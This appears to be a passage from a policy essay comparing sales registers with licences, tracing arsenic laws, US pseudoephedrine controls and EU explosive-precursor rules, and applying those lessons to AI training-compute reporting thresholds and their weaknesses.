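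Other observers thought that the Act had only led poisoners and suicides to choose different substances. Carlisle had expected something similar, telling the Lords that the law could keep arsenic from the ignorant but could not stop people who knew of other poisons. He refused to publish a list of these in case it gave anyone ideas. When Mountcashell asked the next day whether the bill covered corrosive sublimate, a poisonous mercury compound, Lord Campbell replied that it did not, according to Hansard.

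Strychnine, the poison that alarmed the public in the mid-1850s, was also outside the Act. *Check Upon Poisoning*, a March 1856 Spectator article about the death of a Mrs Dove, proposed that nobody should sell any poison to a buyer without a magistrate's permit. The permit would state the exact amount, and the magistrate's office would keep the record. A would-be murderer would then have to go to the authorities before he had the poison. The article also argued that a magistrate could notice if a surgeon obtained far more poison than his practice needed. Three years later, Mill gave up this advance check in his register to spare honest buyers the trip and the chance of a refusal.

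The Act left commercial users alone, and some of the worst poisonings involved them. In 1857 an arsenic solution used to clean a boiler poisoned 340 children at a school in Norwood. In Bradford in 1858, a confectioner wanted plaster of Paris to put in peppermints to save on sugar, and a druggist's assistant sold arsenic instead. About 200 people fell ill and 20 died. A register could hardly have prevented the Bradford poisonings, since the assistant didn't know he was selling arsenic. Colouring the arsenic might have, but the rule required this only before a retail sale, so a shop could lawfully keep white arsenic in its store. The Act did not set out to prevent accidents like these, but in 1874 somebody deliberately put arsenic in a water tank and poisoned 60 miners in Cornwall.

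### Madeleine Smith's three purchases

The 1857 trial of Madeleine Smith, a young woman from a prosperous Glasgow family, was one of the most public tests of the poison book. She was accused of murdering Emile L'Angelier, a clerk with whom she had exchanged passionate letters. She had since agreed to marry another man, and L'Angelier had told a friend he held documents that could stop the wedding. He died on 23 March, and doctors found a large amount of arsenic in his body.

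*Poisons and Poisoners*, an 1891 article in the magazine *The Hospital*, retells the Smith case and criticizes the law. Smith had bought arsenic three times in about a month. She gave an excuse about rats, and the only formality was signing the shop's book. The prosecution therefore easily showed that she had possessed the poison and had last bought it four days before L'Angelier's final illness.

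The dates in the register also helped her. L'Angelier first fell ill on 19 February, but the earliest purchase the prosecution could prove was on 21 February, and the jury acquitted her of trying to poison him on the earlier date. Register entries can help an innocent suspect as well as the police, a benefit that Mill does not mention.

Smith admitted that the reason she gave in the register was false. She said she had used the arsenic as a skin wash and had been embarrassed to tell the druggist. The lie made her look guilty, but the jury had to decide whether to believe her innocent explanation for it.

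The colouring did not settle anything either, because no one had asked the chemists to look for it. The shops had mixed soot into one packet and indigo into the others, so a trace of either in the body might have pointed to her purchases.

Most importantly, the poison book could not show that Madeleine Smith had met L'Angelier on the night he was poisoned. He had returned to Glasgow after receiving a letter from her, and he went out that evening, but apparently nobody saw them together. The jury found the murder charge "not proven", a Scottish verdict that frees the accused without declaring her innocent. According to *The Hospital*, she escaped with her life because nobody could prove they had met.

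In the previous section's invented example, a register raised a murderer's chance of conviction from 5 to 30 per cent. Smith's case shows why the gain could be much smaller. Someone still has to suspect a crime, identify the substance, and connect the buyer with the victim, and the register can help with only part of this. The Hospital conceded that a signature might help trace a criminal now and then, but called it "a very poor protection to the destined victim". It wanted a medical prescription for every sale of poison.

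### From the signed book to the licence

The Pharmacy Act 1868 gave the Pharmaceutical Society most of what it wanted. Only registered pharmacists could sell fifteen named poisons, including strychnine, potassium cyanide and opium. For the most dangerous of these, the seller had to know the buyer or be introduced by someone they both knew, and had to record the sale in a book. The Arsenic Act stayed in force.

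Bartrip thinks this law supplied the enforcement missing since 1851. The society now had a reason to prosecute unqualified grocers who sold poison, because they were taking trade from its members. It had less reason to prosecute a member who kept a sloppy book. In 1879 the *Sanitary Record* was still complaining of "free trade in arsenic", and *The Hospital* wrote in 1891 that giving a false name to the druggist would probably have made little difference.

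Better figures exist for opium, which had to be labelled and sold by a qualified seller, though the sale did not have to be recorded in a register. Deaths from opium fell from 6.4 per million people in 1868 to 4.5 in 1869, but the rate passed 5 again within about a decade and was back at its old level by the end of the century. Among children under five the improvement lasted, with the rate falling from 20.5 per million in the mid-1860s to between 6 and 7 in the 1880s. These figures are not evidence for a register, because opium sales did not require one. If the law caused the falls, the label and the limit on who could sell opium are the likely reasons.

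The Pharmacy and Poisons Act 1933 replaced the Arsenic Act 1851 in Great Britain from May 1936 and set up a board to advise on a list of poisons. The 1851 Act had required the seller to know who the buyer was. For the most dangerous poisons, the seller now had instead to know the buyer as a person to whom the poison could "properly be sold", or see a certificate to that effect. A householder could sign the certificate, but the police had to endorse it if the seller did not know the householder to be responsible. The buyer still signed the book, but the system was no longer purely a register, since a shopkeeper, a neighbour or a police officer could in effect block the sale. The Poisons Act 1972 kept this arrangement for poisons that were not medicines.

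Britain moved to official permission in 2015, when the Deregulation Act amended the 1972 Act. A private person in Great Britain now needs a Home Office licence to buy, import, possess or use a regulated poison such as arsenic. Officials consider why the applicant wants it, whether another substance would do, how they will store it and whether they are fit to have it. The seller must check the licence and record the sale on it. The law still treats people buying for a trade or profession differently. They do not need a licence, though sellers must report any suspicious transaction.

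The main reason for the change was terrorism. In 2014 Britain had begun to license private buyers of certain chemicals that can be used in home-made bombs, following a European regulation, and the government then brought poisons into the same system. This also spared shops from following two sets of rules. Parliament was not prompted by evidence that poisoners were evading the signed register.

By Mill's reasoning, the licence is easier to defend now than it would have been in 1851. He objected to certificates because they burdened honest buyers, who in 1851 included most farmers and anyone with rats. Today householders can buy other rat poisons and hardly anyone needs arsenic at home, so refusing a licence harms very few people. Refusals would affect far more people if the product had millions of ordinary users, and the Victorian argument against certificates still applies to most of those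 users.

### How to recognise a failing register

Convictions for breaking the register's own rules are the easiest thing to check. If there are none, that might mean every seller complies, and test purchases would show whether they do. In the 1850s, a few inspectors asking village grocers for white arsenic could have found out in a week what Taylor did not report until 1864.

It is also worth comparing how many sellers keep a register with how many stock the product. When careful druggists stopped selling small amounts of arsenic, the trade passed to shops that ignored the Act. A register can then look tidy because only the few conscientious sellers left make entries.

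Farr remarked that people generally asked for arsenic to kill rats. If nearly every entry in the register gives the same reason for buying, and no one checks whether buyers have rats, recording the reason doesn't help distinguish between buyers. Occasional visits to buyers would make this information somewhat more useful, but would also make the register more intrusive.

How often the police use a register is harder to interpret. If they never use it, the register may have deterred everyone, or the police may not know how to match its entries to a crime, as the chemists in Glasgow failed to look for soot and indigo. Comparing crimes committed with the recorded item and with its substitutes helps to distinguish these explanations. If arsenic murders fall while strychnine murders rise by as much, offenders have switched poisons and the register has saved no lives.

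Finally, a register needs someone who stands to lose from false entries. The Pharmaceutical Society took action against unqualified grocers because it was losing trade to them. It lost nothing when a buyer gave one of its members a false name, and the buyer had already bought the poison.

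## Registers compared with prescriptions for drug and explosive ingredients

Britain moved private buyers from a signed poison book to a licence only when hardly anyone needed arsenic at home, so its history cannot show how the two would compare for a product in everyday use. After 2004, American states came close to running that comparison with pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines and the main ingredient of most methamphetamine made in the United States. People bought the medicine from pharmacies and made the drug at home, in motel rooms or in cars. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Drug Control* (2013) that these laboratories caught fire and contaminated buildings, and that police recorded more than 21,000 children affected by them between 2002 and 2011.

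### The federal logbook

In 2004 Oklahoma became the first state to make pharmacists keep these medicines behind the counter, ask for photo identification and log every sale. By November 2005 more than 30 states had passed retail sales controls. Congress then set a national minimum in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect during 2006. Under the act, the seller checks the buyer's identification and records the product and quantity. The buyer signs and gives a name, an address, and the date and time.

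The American law on cold medicine is close to Mill's register, but it does not require buyers to say what the medicine is for, presumably because anyone could claim to have a cold. It also bans sales of more than 3.6 grams a day or 9 grams a month to each customer, whereas Mill would have let a buyer take any amount he was willing to sign for.

Laboratory numbers were already falling when most of the state laws began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the laws too much credit. Because 35 states acted at different times between 2004 and 2006, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states that already had a law with states that did not yet have one. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. They estimated that the laws cut the number of laboratories police discovered by 36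 per cent, or about five a month in a state where they had previously found fourteen. The fall was 54 per cent for laboratories that could make between two and eight ounces at a time, and 32 per cent for smaller ones.

Police find only some laboratories, and the laws may have helped them find a larger share, since some forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks. If so, the true fall was somewhat larger than 36 per cent, and the logbooks served the purpose Mill intended for a register.

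The supply of the drug hardly changed. Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in its price, no fall in its purity, and no change in drug arrests or in positive tests at workplaces and hospitals. Their most likely explanation is that laboratories in Mexico made up the difference. They point out that the laws burdened honest customers and shops, but they did not measure that burden. In *Drugs and Crime in the US*, a county-level study, D'Este (2015) found a similar fall in laboratories, and 8 to 16 per cent less property and violent crime. That would be a large extra benefit, but D'Este labelled the draft preliminary and incomplete.

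### How groups of buyers got round the books

Police across the country reported over 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, but over 15,000 in 2010. Officials told GAO that incidents rose again mainly because makers had found a simpler way to produce small batches with less of the medicine, and because they had organised what police call smurfing. An organiser recruits people who each buy the legal amount, often at several shops, and then pools the packets. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for between $30 and $100, so it was easy to find recruits, who included students, pensioners and homeless people.

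An organiser who wanted 90 grams a month, ten times the limit, could have ten recruits each buy 9 grams, split across three shops. All thirty entries would be lawful, and each would look like a purchase by someone with a cold. Even one person could exceed the monthly limit by going from shop to shop, since no pharmacist could see another's book. Police had to visit each shop and copy the pages.

One small packet of arsenic could kill, so a single register entry might identify the murderer. With pseudoephedrine, the warning sign is the total amount a person buys, and no single shop's register shows that total if the person buys from several shops. A customer who splits a large purchase of compute among several cloud providers would create the same problem.

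States responded by linking the shops' logbooks. By the end of 2012, 19 states had electronic systems that checked each sale against a central database and sent the shop an instruction to refuse any that would exceed the limit. Seventeen of them shared one system, which the medicine manufacturers paid for. In 2011 that system blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, or just under 3 per cent of those attempted.

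Linking the records stops a lone buyer who uses his own name from exceeding the limit. It does much less to stop a group, because ten people who each stay within the limit break no rule that the database can check. False identification weakens the system further. Police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system had blocked one of their purchases.

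Refusing sales also made suspects harder to identify, which legislators may not have expected. Earlier systems in Indiana and Tennessee only reported anyone who went over the limit, and police could use that offence to get a search warrant. The new system blocked the excess sale, so police lost that lead. Mill's register would have let the sale go ahead and kept the entry as evidence. The electronic records still helped with suspects the police already knew about. A Tennessee task force set an alert on one man, learned by email when he next bought the medicine, and established that he had sold it to someone making the drug in Mississippi.

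### What happened in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010. GAO's counts of incidents reported in each state include dump sites and seized equipment as well as working laboratories.

| State | Rule | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Tracking from 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
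| Oklahoma | Tracking from 2006 | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | Tracking from 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Oregon | Prescription from 2006 | 632 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington | Tracking from late 2011 | 962 | 240 | 46 | 33 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from 2010 | 561 | 182 | 937 | 321 |
| Alabama | Tracking from 2011 | 803 | 249 | 719 | 293 |

The three states that had tracked sales longest were back to their pre-rebound numbers or well above them, and Tennessee had nearly returned to its 2004 level. The Tennessee Comptroller's *Comptroller Releases Report on Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013) also concluded that small laboratories were continuing despite the tracking laws.

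The evidence for prescription rules is less clear than it looks in the table. Oregon's count of reported laboratories fell by 95 per cent between 2005 and 2011, but Washington's fell by 94 per cent without a prescription rule. In 2011, Alabama's count fell almost as sharply as Mississippi's. Federal money for cleaning up laboratories had run out for most of that year, so police had less reason to report them.

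GAO tried to separate the rule's effect from these other influences with a statistical model that compared Oregon with states that had no such rule. It estimated that the prescription requirement cut Oregon's rate by more than 90 per cent. That figure deserves some caution because Oregon had few laboratories left by 2006, the federal logbook arrived at almost the same time, and two studies published in 2012 had reached the opposite conclusion. GAO's second method also showed a fall but could not measure its size.

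Mississippi is a better test because it acted four years after the federal law, when it still had many laboratories. In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) compared the state with a weighted mix of other places that resembled it before the change. Over the next two years police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77 per cent fewer than the 3,403 in the mix. The researchers then repeated the comparison for each other state as if it had changed its law, and none showed as large a fall.

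Kentucky and Tennessee made up about half of the mix, and both were already tracking sales electronically. The result is therefore close to a direct comparison of a prescription requirement with a linked register, and the prescription requirement did far better at removing small laboratories.

The prescription rule had no measurable effect on the price of methamphetamine. Cunningham and colleagues put Mexico's share of American consumption at roughly 80 per cent, so a state could lose most of its small laboratories without running short. They conclude that the benefit was mostly limited to reducing the damage laboratories do. In 2005 clean-up cost $29 million across the country and injuries cost $32 million, out of a total of $23 billion for methamphetamine abuse.

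People also crossed state lines for the medicine. In a little over two years, buyers with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states that tracked sales, though some were no doubt treating colds. These purchases could be counted only because those states kept registers, which suggests that a prescription rule in one state is easier to enforce if neighbouring states record sales. Arkansas and Alabama later changed their laws so that most Mississippi residents needed a prescription there too.

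### What the prescription cost honest buyers

Mississippi pharmacies, excluding Walmart, sold or dispensed about 749,000 packets of pseudoephedrine medicine in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011. The lost buyers included both people buying for drug laboratories and people with congestion. If the people with congestion had switched to phenylephrine, the decongestant that manufacturers offer as a replacement, its sales should have risen, but they fell slightly. That might mean that many of the lost sales had been going to laboratories, or that legitimate buyers thought phenylephrine did not work or went without a decongestant. GAO could not tell which, and recalls of some phenylephrine products make the sales figures harder to interpret.

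By Mill's standard, this is the most important gap in the evidence, because a rule that makes honest buyers give up is a material impediment. Indirect evidence suggests the burden was mild. Pharmacy boards in both states received few complaints or none, doctors' associations reported little extra work, and many patients could get a prescription by telephone. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence about people without a doctor or insurance, for whom the rule was most expensive.

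The Mississippi rule removed about 1,300 small laboratories a year. If each would have cost $3,000, a figure that combines an Indiana police estimate for officers' time and equipment with the cost of clean-up in Mississippi, the rule saves around $4 million a year. Mississippi pharmacies filled about 170,000 more prescriptions in 2011 than in 2009. By this rough calculation, and on these costs alone, the rule breaks even if each of those prescriptions cost its buyer about $23 in time and fees. Counting burns and neglected children would raise the break-even figure, and counting honest people who gave up on the medicine would lower it.

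### Records of bulk sales

The American logbooks covered shop sales to millions of people. Records seem to have worked better higher up the supply chain. In a 2025 systematic review, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray assessed 37 attempts in several countries to control drug ingredients and counted 14 as effective. Five of the ten rules aimed at wholesale trade worked, compared with seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales.

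One of the successful controls was largely a register. From 1989, American wholesalers had to keep records of their sales of listed chemicals and let police inspect those records. Heroin prices rose by 93 per cent and cocaine prices by 36 per cent. The effect lasted two to five years for heroin and one to two years for cocaine. Giommoni and colleagues warn that about a quarter of the studies they reviewed had a high risk of counting an unrelated change as an effect, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

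A record may still work better when buyers are few and their orders are large, because an unusual order stands out and a wholesaler's customer cannot easily recruit many people to buy drums of solvent for them.

The same law also shows how an exemption can undo a rule. According to Dobkin and colleagues, it covered pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in finished medicines, and methamphetamine makers switched to products that were still exempt. Congress tightened the rules three times between 1993 and 2000 but still exempted blister packs, so cold medicine became their preferred ingredient.

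### Explosive ingredients in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers chemicals that people can use to make explosives at home, many of which are also household or garden products. It bars the general public from certain substances above a set concentration. The public can still buy weak hydrogen peroxide as a disinfectant, for example, but not strong solutions. Member states may let private people apply for a licence to buy some of the stronger products. Businesses that need them for their work are exempt from the ban, but sellers must report suspicious transactions by any customer to the authorities.

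A concentration limit restricts products rather than people, so someone buying a weak solution to clean a cut doesn't have to meet an official or sign anything. The old British rule about colouring arsenic had a similar aim.

Under the reporting duty, the buyer's stated purpose has a use that Mill did not mention. In his register, the answer stays in the book until someone dies. Under the European rule, a customer who cannot explain why he wants a large quantity may prompt a report the same day. The duty burdens only customers who seem odd to a shopkeeper, but it depends on the shopkeeper's judgement, which may be poor or prejudiced.

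An earlier regulation, in force from September 2014, also let governments allow the public to buy a few of the restricted chemicals if the seller registered each sale. This was a version of Mill's register. The Union dropped the option in its 2019 regulation and kept the licence.

It is hard to say whether that was justified. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2018), reports that the official evaluation of the earlier regulation found "significant challenges". The European Commission names five terrorist attacks in which the bombers used home-made explosives, the first in Paris in 2015 and the last in Lyon in 2019. All of them came after the earlier rules took effect and before the new ones did, on 1 February 2021. They show that determined people could still get what they needed, but nobody can count those who tried and failed. The rules also took effect across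 the whole Union at once, so member states can't be compared in the way American researchers compared US states. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) lists 2 February 2026 as the Commission's deadline under Article 21 for evaluating the newer regulation. That evaluation would be most useful if it gave the number of suspicious-transaction reports that led police to a plot.

### Choosing between a record and a permission

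Choosing between a register and a prescription requirement takes an estimate of how many buyers are honest, and how many of those would go without the product if they needed a prescription. Nobody had this estimate for pseudoephedrine. Legislators could have come closer to one by comparing sales per head in places with many methamphetamine laboratories and places with few, since colds are about equally common in both. If nearly all buyers are honest, a prescription requirement burdens a great many people to stop a few, and a register is easier to justify. But the register is also less useful in that case, because one suspicious entry among millions of innocent ones is hard to notice.

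Separate records kept by each seller can work if one purchase is enough for the crime and police know which substance to look for, but they are close to useless if the crime requires a large total. Even combined records will miss a group whose members each buy a little, unless someone also searches for links between buyers. That search would mean looking into the lives of many people who have done nothing wrong, which should count as a drawback of the register.

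Requiring permission burdens honest buyers little when they have a good substitute, as arsenic buyers did in other rat poisons. When criminals have a good substitute, neither a register nor a prescription rule is effective, so the result depends on which crime the rule is meant to prevent. Methamphetamine users could replace the local product with imports, so neither the logbook nor the prescription did much about addiction. People running small laboratories could not easily replace cold medicine, however, and Mississippi's prescription rule can be defended for the fires and contaminated houses it prevented.

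## Setting the amount of computing that must be reported

American law bars customers from buying more than 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month. Most rules on AI compute instead set a reporting threshold, which a developer may exceed but must then notify the authorities.

The threshold exempts almost everybody from reporting. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each one achieves 35 per cent of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, a university with 300 chips would need three years of continuous work on a single model to reach 10^25 FLOP, the lowest general threshold now in law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a study of possible institutions for governing AI, says that only a few companies are capable of the largest training runs and that each does one or two a year.

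The Arsenic Act of 1851 regulated small purchases more strictly than large ones, since only orders of ten pounds or more could be exempt from the colouring rule. This made some sense, because a pinch could kill and the size of an order was weak evidence of the buyer's purpose. A man who ordered ten pounds probably ran a workshop.

Quantity is even weaker evidence of purpose for compute than for poison. Nearly every firm that trains a model on this scale wants to sell a product, and a fraudster can use a model that somebody else trained. The case for watching the largest users is that more compute tends to produce a more capable model, which could do more harm in the wrong hands. A compute threshold is therefore more like a list of factories developing new poisons than like the druggist's book. Officials would know from the list which products to examine, though the police would not get a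 suspect from it.

### The figures in American and European law

President Biden's order of October 2023 set the American reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, with a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and two American states have since adopted thresholds of their own. A September 2026 survey in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European Union's threshold as still in force.

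| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it requires | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Notify the government of current and planned training, report how the weights are protected, share safety-test results | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
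| California's frontier AI act, 2025 | 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Disclosure duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same two figures | Disclosure duties | Signed, effective January 2027 |

The Commerce Department had proposed regulations to carry out the 2023 order. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced them in September 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, describes quarterly reports that would have covered the next six months. The requirement would also have applied to anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 chips of the kind described above.

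Under the European rule, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It does not have to wait for permission, so the notice by itself is close to an entry in Mill's register. The duties to test the model and reduce its risks are much heavier, and a critic can object to them without objecting to the notice.

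Governments can also use the reporting threshold to require a licence, which would let them move from receiving notices to refusing permission without changing the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a possible later stage in which governments would let only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky models.

### A sixty-day training run

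Suppose a firm rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. At 10^15 operations a second and 35 per cent use, they perform:

10,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This total is above the European threshold and below the American ones. The firm has used 14.4 million chip-hours, which cost $36 million at $2.50 each. A notice that took $100,000 of staff time to prepare would add less than 0.3 per cent to the bill. No firm would give up the project over that, so the notice easily meets Mill's standard of "no material impediment". To reach 10^26 FLOP, the firm would have to use the same chips for eleven months, or rent about 55,000 of them for 60 days at a cost of nearly $200 million.

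Heim and Koessler give lower estimates of about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assume a rent of $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and their figures imply about twice as much useful work from each chip. The cost of reaching a given threshold is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly three, even before counting staff and failed experiments.

The 35 per cent figure also matters for checking a report. A cloud provider that knows only the chip-hours can work out that the run used at most 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips had done useful work only 19 per cent of the time, the firm would have paid the same bill and finished just below the European threshold. The customer is in the best position to know the true percentage.

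Suppose the firm splits the work equally between two providers. Each rents out 5,000 chips, bills $18 million and can account for about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm must still notify the Commission, because the European duty falls on the developer and depends on the model's total computation. But if the law relied on each provider to report customers who passed 10^25 FLOP, neither would report this one. Organisers of cold-medicine purchases got around separate pharmacy logbooks in the same way, by splitting their purchases among pharmacies.

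Developers have generally kept the chips training a model together because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Training across several sites may be getting easier, and Hyperdimensional's newsletter post *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* treats this as a new difficulty for regulators. The post accepts thresholds as a way to get a few large laboratories to talk to the government, but expects them to be ineffective for any regulation that imposes real costs on developers.

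An honest declaration from the developer would solve the two-provider problem, but governments have few ways to check one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the regimes it reviews rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to tell whether a figure is accurate or whether a developer has left out a run.

Honest developers may also count compute differently. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run, because later adjustments usually take about 1 per cent as much compute and many firms make them repeatedly. The European Act's preamble also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. A firm that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 5 × 10^24 on artificial data would be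 below the threshold by the first method and above it by the second.

### The dispute over compute as a sign of danger

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when officials can still ask for precautions. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider could confirm it without seeing the developer's data or designs. Models trained with more compute also cost more, so the duty falls on firms that can afford it. A developer that cuts compute to escape the rule will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same.

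Heim and Koessler treat compute as an indirect measure of danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Each of these relationships is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the differences in risk between models. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" and conclude that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, while the test results should determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

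In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend thresholds by comparing the harm a badly placed one could do in different kinds of rules. It could do serious damage in a rule that limits what developers may do with a system, but they see much less risk in rules about process, such as registering a system or documenting its risks. They say the worst result in a registration rule is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended, a risk they call practically negligible.

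That is nearly Mill's argument for the poison book, but it leaves out his suspicion of preventive power. Casper and colleagues consider the objection that registration could lead to stricter rules, but reply that officials would have to be persuaded by the evidence and that a democracy should not be protected from information. Mill might have accepted this reply if a legislature debated each step. It is less reassuring when an agency can attach new duties to an old threshold without another vote.

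Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds as currently written are likely to fail. She points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number. She also notes that some known problems, such as writing toxic text and leaking private training data, tend to get worse as models grow, even far below both thresholds. Finally, she doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

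Her most concrete evidence is a set of small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. She credits much of the improvement to better data and methods. The comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because a model with few parameters can still use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on more data. BLOOM was also the older model. Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are gradual progress, not a way to evade the rule, but they agree that such progress makes any fixed threshold less meaningful.

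Some of Hooker's objections are stronger than others when applied to a reporting duty. If a threshold catches harmless models, the harm is some unnecessary forms, as Casper and colleagues say. Light paperwork does not reduce the harm of missing dangerous models, because officials may believe their list is complete when it is not. A government that uses a threshold should therefore say openly that models below it may be dangerous too.

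### How the evidence has changed since 2024

The main practical problem with a fixed threshold is that training compute doubles roughly every six months. The largest runs become ten times larger in about 20 months, so a threshold set at the leading edge soon covers many models well behind it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A rule written for a handful of firms would then cover far more developers, and officials would have many more notices to read.

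Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a regulator who wants to keep watching a given level of capability has to lower the threshold. Sparing smaller firms, however, requires raising it. Heim and Koessler give both arguments without choosing between them, since the answer also depends on how well society learns to cope with capable models.

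Distillation is a quicker way to get below the reporting threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on its answers. The student may perform nearly as well, and training it takes much less compute. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this strategy may not work in Europe, where the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. A rule based only on compute lacks that second test. But if the same firm made both models, officials who received its notice about the teacher would at least know to look at what it made next.

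Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, might therefore perform like one trained with between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. California's act counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its total, but that helps only a little because these methods add a lot of capability for little compute.

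Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model the company had released earlier that year. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after the pre-training stage. OpenAI did not publish its own figures, but the estimate weakens a common defence of thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from the GPT-4 period, relied on the leading language models consistently being those trained with the most compute. This may still be true over several years and across the industry, but it can't be assumed for any particular pair of models.

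The thresholds do not count inference compute, which is the compute a model uses after release. A model may work through a problem at length before answering, or try many answers and keep the best, and both use more compute each time someone uses the model. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might in this way match one above it. Ansari found that none of the threshold regimes he examined addressed inference. He gives a hypothetical case in which a developer uses heavy inference to reach a capability with 10^24 FLOP of training that would otherwise take 10^26.

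Ord expects that extra inference compute will at some point stop improving an older model, and he doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. He also explains why inference would be difficult to include in the threshold. Training happens once, and the developer can add up the compute it uses, but the total for inference depends on how each customer uses the model.

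This difficulty matters a great deal under Mill's reasoning. A notice about a training run covers one company's project, but counting inference would mean keeping track of customers, including people who ask a model about their health or debts. On privacy, Ansari similarly notes that monitoring individual queries affects users in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Counting inference is the most obvious way to fix a compute threshold, but it would turn a limited record about a few firms into a detailed record about the public.

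### Revenue, spending and capability as alternatives

California and New York use revenue alongside compute, placing their heavier duties only on developers of very large models that, together with affiliated companies, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue shows who can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor test of danger, because a new firm with billions from investors and hardly any customers would fall below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from a group of experts, concluded that general thresholds based on the developer rather than the model seem undesirable. Its position on compute was close to Heim and Koessler's, and it recommended using compute, if at all, as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

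Under Mill's standard, a revenue threshold is useful only for exempting small firms from duties that would be a real obstacle to them. A one-page notice is not a real obstacle, so exempting them from it has no benefit.

A spending threshold, like the $100 million in California's vetoed bill of 2024, adjusts to some extent as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At the prices in the example above, $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP today and would buy about 10^26 two years later. The burden on small developers would therefore stay about the same, but increasingly capable models would fall outside the rule. A fixed FLOP threshold would instead cover smaller developers over time, because the cost of crossing 10^26 would fall from nearly $200 million today to about $50 million after a little over four years.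 Spending is also easier to disguise than computation, since a firm that owns its chips or gets a discount from a partner can dispute what the training cost.

A threshold based on capability comes closest to measuring what people fear. President Trump's order of June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, uses capability instead of compute. Federal agencies are to develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and the results will determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Companies are then asked to let the government examine such models for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. All of this is voluntary, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly prohibits licensing or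 preclearance requirements.

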